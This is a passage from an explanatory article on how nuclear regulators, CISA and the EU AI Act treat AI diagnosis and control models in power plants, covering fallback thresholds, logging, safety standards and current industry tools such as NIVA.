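They also warn about using a model for a new job. Their example is a camera system trained to spot fires in an auxiliary building, which a plant then wants to use in a room containing safety equipment. The software is the same, but its test results came from the auxiliary building. A diagnosis model bought from a similar plant has the same problem.

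Another concern is common-cause failure, in which one defect affects several places at once. If twenty reactors use the same model, their pooled records help to measure its error rate, as the Tennessee Eastman section described, but a fault missing from its training data could go unrecognized at all twenty.

The regulators list practical questions about the operators' role that a company should settle in advance, such as how operators will know they need to step in, how they take over, and when they may hand a function back to the AI. They suggest alarms for questionable performance and displays that show uncertainty, but give no limits for either.

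The three regulators state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and if one of them accepts an AI system, the other two may still refuse a similar one. It is probably still useful to applicants, because it shows which questions the staff of all three are likely to ask.

### The security agencies' advice

The second text, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), covers the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The American cybersecurity agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote it with seven partner agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It applies to waterworks and power grids as much as to reactors, and deals with physical safety as well as attacks.

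CISA's most useful advice for continuous validation is to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a performance or safety standard. It gives no numbers, so each plant has to choose its own. Suppose engineers approved a diagnosis model on the assumption that it averages one false alarm a month, and they decide to withdraw it after any month with four or more. If false alarms come at random, a model that still performs as approved will reach four about once every four and a half years. If its true rate has risen to five a month, there is about a 73% chance that they will withdraw it after the first month.

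A threshold like this works because false alarms are frequent enough to count. Misdiagnoses of real faults matter most, but they are so rare that a rule requiring several would never trigger in time. Fallback thresholds therefore have to use frequent events, such as false alarms, failed input checks and missing data.

CISA also wants plants to log the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and to give the AI its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of people and other machines. Investigators could then see whether an operator or the software changed a setting. For decision support, the log should also record what the display showed and what the operator did next, because otherwise the plant can't tell whether people are catching the model's errors.

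Where AI changes control logic directly, CISA advises adding points where a person must intervene, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the plant's state. It advises caution with any AI that influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It also prefers that the plant push data out to the AI, rather than give the AI a permanent connection into the plant's network. This is similar to the one-way link that protects a trip.

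Staff should learn to check AI output by other means, including vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. Operators could check a high-relevance variable in the same ways.

### Doubts about explanations and language models

CISA's advice on explanations is somewhat mixed. It recommends that operators ask for clear documentation of how the AI reached its output, and that plants explore interpretable models and explanation tools. It also notes that developers designed these tools for people who build AI models, and says it is an open question whether they are adequate for operational technology. Both positions can be reasonable, since an explanation may be worth having even if it isn't good enough to rely on. But a supplier could quote the recommendations in its marketing and leave out the doubt.

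CISA warns more firmly about language models, saying they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments because AI can make up plausible but false information. It expects language models to run mostly on business networks, perhaps using data exported from the plant, and predictive models to run closer to the equipment. Argonne's arrangement can follow this advice as long as the language model does not influence PRO-AID's diagnosis.

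CISA's advice on updating models is harder to follow. It recommends continuously refining them with new plant data to improve precision and reduce errors, as well as continuous validation and testing before use. It doesn't mention that each new version starts without the old one's operating record.

CISA's sample assessment of a business case has a similar gap. In it, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The assessment lists only one risk, replacing equipment too early, and its measures of success are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness. It sets no limit on missed failures, which may be acceptable for a generator used only to earn money. But an emergency generator has to start when the grid fails, so a missed fault is the main danger.

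This guidance is voluntary too, and CISA and its partners state that it creates no policy and imposes no requirement. A plant can still make parts of it binding through its contracts. CISA suggests asking suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, and to let the plant switch AI features off. A supplier that has signed a disclosure clause has to tell one customer about a misdiagnosis discovered at another, which the customer could not find out alone.

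### When the EU AI Act applies to a plant model

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A plant model can become one in two ways.

The first concerns critical infrastructure. The Act lists AI that companies intend to use as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Power stations, nuclear or not, fall under electricity supply, but chemical works are not on the list, however dangerous their processes.

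The second treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as those on pressure equipment or equipment for explosive atmospheres, and an outside body must assess that product. This could apply to a chemical plant whose supplier builds a machine-learning component into a pressure vessel's protection. It usually would not cover a separate diagnosis program on a control-room screen.

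The Act as adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Its introduction describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it or the people around it, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example. It's not obvious that a diagnosis model qualifies. A supplier could argue that the trip protects the plant and the model only informs people. A regulator could answer that a wrong diagnosis might lead an operator to override the trip, so the model's failure endangers people.

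The model becomes harder to classify as a safety component as the plant's other layers of protection become more independent, which strengthens the supplier's argument in a plant that has followed the nuclear regulators' advice and would stay safe whatever the model displayed. This result is defensible, since legal duties are supposed to match the risk. But it means that the fewest legal duties to log, monitor and report may apply to models in the best-protected plants.

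Listed systems are also exempt if they pose no significant risk, including because they don't materially influence a decision. The exemption covers tasks such as narrow procedural work and preparatory work, so a program that finds old maintenance reports would probably qualify. A diagnosis shown to an operator during an upset is meant to influence the decision, so the exemption doesn't seem to fit it well.

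### What the Act requires

| Duty | What the Act requires | What it would mean for a diagnosis model |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | People must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it | Operators can reject a diagnosis and switch the display off |
| Accuracy and robustness | The supplier declares the accuracy and makes the system resilient to errors and faults, for instance with backup or fail-safe plans | The manual states how often diagnoses are right and what happens if a sensor fails |
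| Logging | The system records events automatically, and the supplier and user keep the logs under their control for at least six months | Engineers can reconstruct what the model received and reported |
| Monitoring after sale | The supplier collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life; the user watches its operation and reports risks | Plants send confirmed misdiagnoses back to the supplier |

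The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, which leaves the figure to standards and the supplier. The human-oversight duty also includes making people aware of automation bias.

Six months of logs is too short to learn anything about misdiagnoses, because the plant in the worked example would have about two abnormal events in that time. It would have to keep its records for as long as the model is in use, and preferably longer.

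The reporting rules also leave out most of the useful evidence. Suppliers must report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They must report such a disruption within two days of learning of it. If the model misdiagnoses a blockage and the trip shuts the plant down safely, the supplier usually does not have to file a serious-incident report, even though other plants could learn the most from this kind of event. They would hear about it only if the supplier's own monitoring detected it and the supplier told them.

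Under the Act, future changes such as retraining don't count as a substantial modification, and need no new assessment, if the supplier describes them in the original assessment. A planned monthly retraining could therefore make the statistical evidence obsolete without affecting the legal approval. The supplier should at least describe the tests for each new version along with the planned changes.

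For infrastructure, the supplier normally carries out the assessment without an outside body. Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for infrastructure, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the Act, systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. A plant that installs a model before December 2027 could therefore run it for years without these duties, which gives it a reason to buy early and then avoid significant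 changes to the model.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

A law that requires "appropriate" accuracy needs standards to define that term, and the standards for plant safety are unfinished. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, publish technical reports, which only provide information, and technical specifications, which can contain requirements but have less agreement behind them than full standards.

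ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a technical report on AI and functional safety, the field that deals with trips and similar systems. It sorts uses of AI by their relation to a safety function, from AI that makes decisions within the safety system to AI separated so well that it cannot affect that system. An intermediate category covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by making it act more often. An advisory diagnosis model most naturally belongs in this category. It counts as fully separate only if its advice cannot lead to extra upsets or overrides, which is hard to show when a person acts on the advice.

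The report also grades AI technology by how far existing safety methods can deal with it. Some simple models can go through the ordinary process for safety software. Others need additional methods, and nobody has identified sufficient methods for the rest. Because this is a technical report, an engineer can use it to organise an argument but can't claim compliance with it.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to supply the missing requirements, with guidance and examples. The committees were still drafting it in 2025. IEC TR 63468 (2023), also a technical report, covers AI applications in the instrumentation, control and electrical systems of nuclear plants.

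Both groups of agencies noted a lack of suitable AI standards. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC thought the nuclear field was unlikely to have AI-specific consensus standards soon. For functional safety, their reading list includes only conventional standards, such as IEC 61508. More than a year later, CISA wrote that international AI standards mostly suit ordinary information technology. The standards it recommends, from the European body ETSI, cover cybersecurity, so a model can meet them all and be secure against attack but still misidentify a leak as an overfilled tank.

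### What American reactors use AI for

With so little settled, American plants have mostly started by using AI for paperwork. In August 2026, after a six-month pilot, the company Atomic Canyon made its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) available to the North American nuclear fleet. It developed NIVA with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute. Atomic Canyon (2026) describes one assistant that answers technical questions with citations to its sources, and another that searches reports of past events by meaning instead of by keyword. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) attributes the demand partly to a shortage of engineers and other technical staff.

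World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that Atomic Canyon trained its search models on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. A related product works inside individual plants with their own procedures, engineering records and maintenance history. The Diablo Canyon plant in California installed a version in 2024, reportedly the first generative AI on site at an American nuclear plant.

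Other companies sell similar tools. IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese news item relaying a report in IEEE Spectrum, says that nearly all 94 American reactors had an opportunity to bring AI into their operations during the year and that most accepted. However, the product it describes in most detail only searches databases and helps plants send documents to the government sooner. Trey Lauderdale, who runs Atomic Canyon, doesn't expect AI to make decisions about plant operation even in the long term, because of regulation and risk.

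None of these tools sends commands to a plant, but they can still fall outside region 1 of the regulators' grid, which is based on the effect of a failure. The regulators place help with maintaining safety systems in region 3, where an unnoticed error could have serious results. Suppose an engineer asks for past failures of a certain relief valve, and the search finds four of the five reports. The citations let the engineer check those four but don't reveal the fifth, which may describe the one defect that matters. Because the whole fleet uses the same assistant, every plant that asks may miss the same report.

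Besides search, the plan for NIVA includes a troubleshooting assistant, which Atomic Canyon is developing to guide users through technical questions using vetted information. A pilot is due later in 2026. The assistant will still be a document tool if it only directs technicians to the right manual page, but suggesting which of two pumps has failed would make it a diagnosis model, which needs different evidence.

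One application is already closer to the reactor. Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* includes a September 2025 item about an IAEA award to Blue Wave AI Labs and two plant owners, Constellation and Southern Nuclear. Their software forecasts thermal limits in boiling-water reactors, the margins that keep fuel from overheating. Such forecasts can be compared with what the reactor later does, much like NAMAC's predictions, so errors should show up far sooner than in a diagnosis of rare faults.

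### Faster licence documents

AI has also been used to prepare the documents on which a plant's safety limits are based. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* describes an experiment in which a US Department of Energy team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, instead of the four to six weeks a team of people would need. The NRC also took part.

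Faster drafting does not necessarily make checking faster. If a specialist can properly review 20 pages a day, the 208 pages drafted in one day take more than two working weeks to check, and the delay has moved from writing to reviewing. FedScoop also quotes an NRC official who told a symposium that subject experts always validate what AI produces. That is the right approach, but people do less of this kind of checking when the software is usually right. A wrong number in a safety analysis could also end up in a trip setting and make the protection layer itself faulty.

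AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) strongly opposes the whole effort, which it describes as undermining nuclear regulation. It points out that AI companies want five to fifty gigawatts of extra power by 2028, but nuclear plants often take ten to twenty years to develop, so the companies have begun pressing for faster deployment. This pressure is a good reason to ask who checks the documents and how much time the reviewers get, though it doesn't show that any particular document is wrong.

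### The NRC's planned strategy

The NRC's current AI plan covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports from the agency's seventh AI workshop that a "reformulated" strategy was a few months away and would set goals for 2027 and beyond.

There, officials spoke mostly about the agency's own work. Caroline Carusone, its chief AI officer since June 2026, wants to measure success by whether inspectors spend less time on administration and reviewers find information faster, not by the number of tools. The agency's latest list of AI uses had only four entries, including Microsoft's Copilot and an in-house program called SimplifAI.

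She said that when companies use AI in their plants, the NRC needs to understand what the AI does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail, and that the agency is evaluating where its regulatory approach may need to change. These are the right questions for a diagnosis model, but FedScoop doesn't report any plan to set limits or prescribe tests. The NRC's newest joint project, with French and German organisations, is about using language software to analyse reports of past events, so the new strategy may cover documents much more than control rooms.

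### Plans for AI throughout a reactor's life

In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Modern Physics presented a plan to use AI from the design to the maintenance of a reactor called the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES). The reactor would breed fuel, convert spent fuel and generate power.

ADANES is subcritical, so its chain reaction dies out unless a particle accelerator keeps supplying neutrons. Switching off the beam stops the reaction, whatever any software outputs. This is an advantage for anyone who wants to add AI, because one important safe action is simple and needs no diagnosis. But the fuel still produces decay heat after the beam is off. The accelerator, its target and the reactor also affect one another strongly, which makes steady operation harder.

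The Institute of Modern Physics' *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026) lists five layers: shared data, models that include physics, control of the physical system, coordination of AI agents and "continuous evolution". The AI is meant to combine data with physics and expert knowledge, which is a sensible response to the weaknesses of purely statistical models. In the China News Service report *我国首创人工智能赋能核能技术路线全球首发*, 孙 and 郑 (2026) relay the claim that this approach has resolved the conflict between opaque AI and an industry that tolerates no safety failures.

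Nothing published with the plan supports so strong a claim. CiADS, the facility for testing the reactor design, is still under construction, and the institute lists engineering tests, demonstration and industrial use as separate stages. The institute doesn't explain in its announcement what takes over when the AI is wrong. The continuous-evolution layer raises the greatest difficulty, because CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that earlier proof of performance can quickly become obsolete when a system keeps changing.

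The United States has similar plans, so the two countries differ mostly in what they use today. POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) reports that Idaho National Laboratory and the chip company Nvidia are working on Prometheus, a project to demonstrate an AI-driven autonomous reactor. According to FedScoop, the three-year project has $60 million in federal funding and covers everything from manufacturing to operation.

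A reactor run by AI would fall in region 4 of the regulators' grid, where either the AI must work properly or more robust systems must contain its failures. Without an accepted way to calculate how often the AI will fail, the designers in both countries will have to base most of their safety argument on those other systems.
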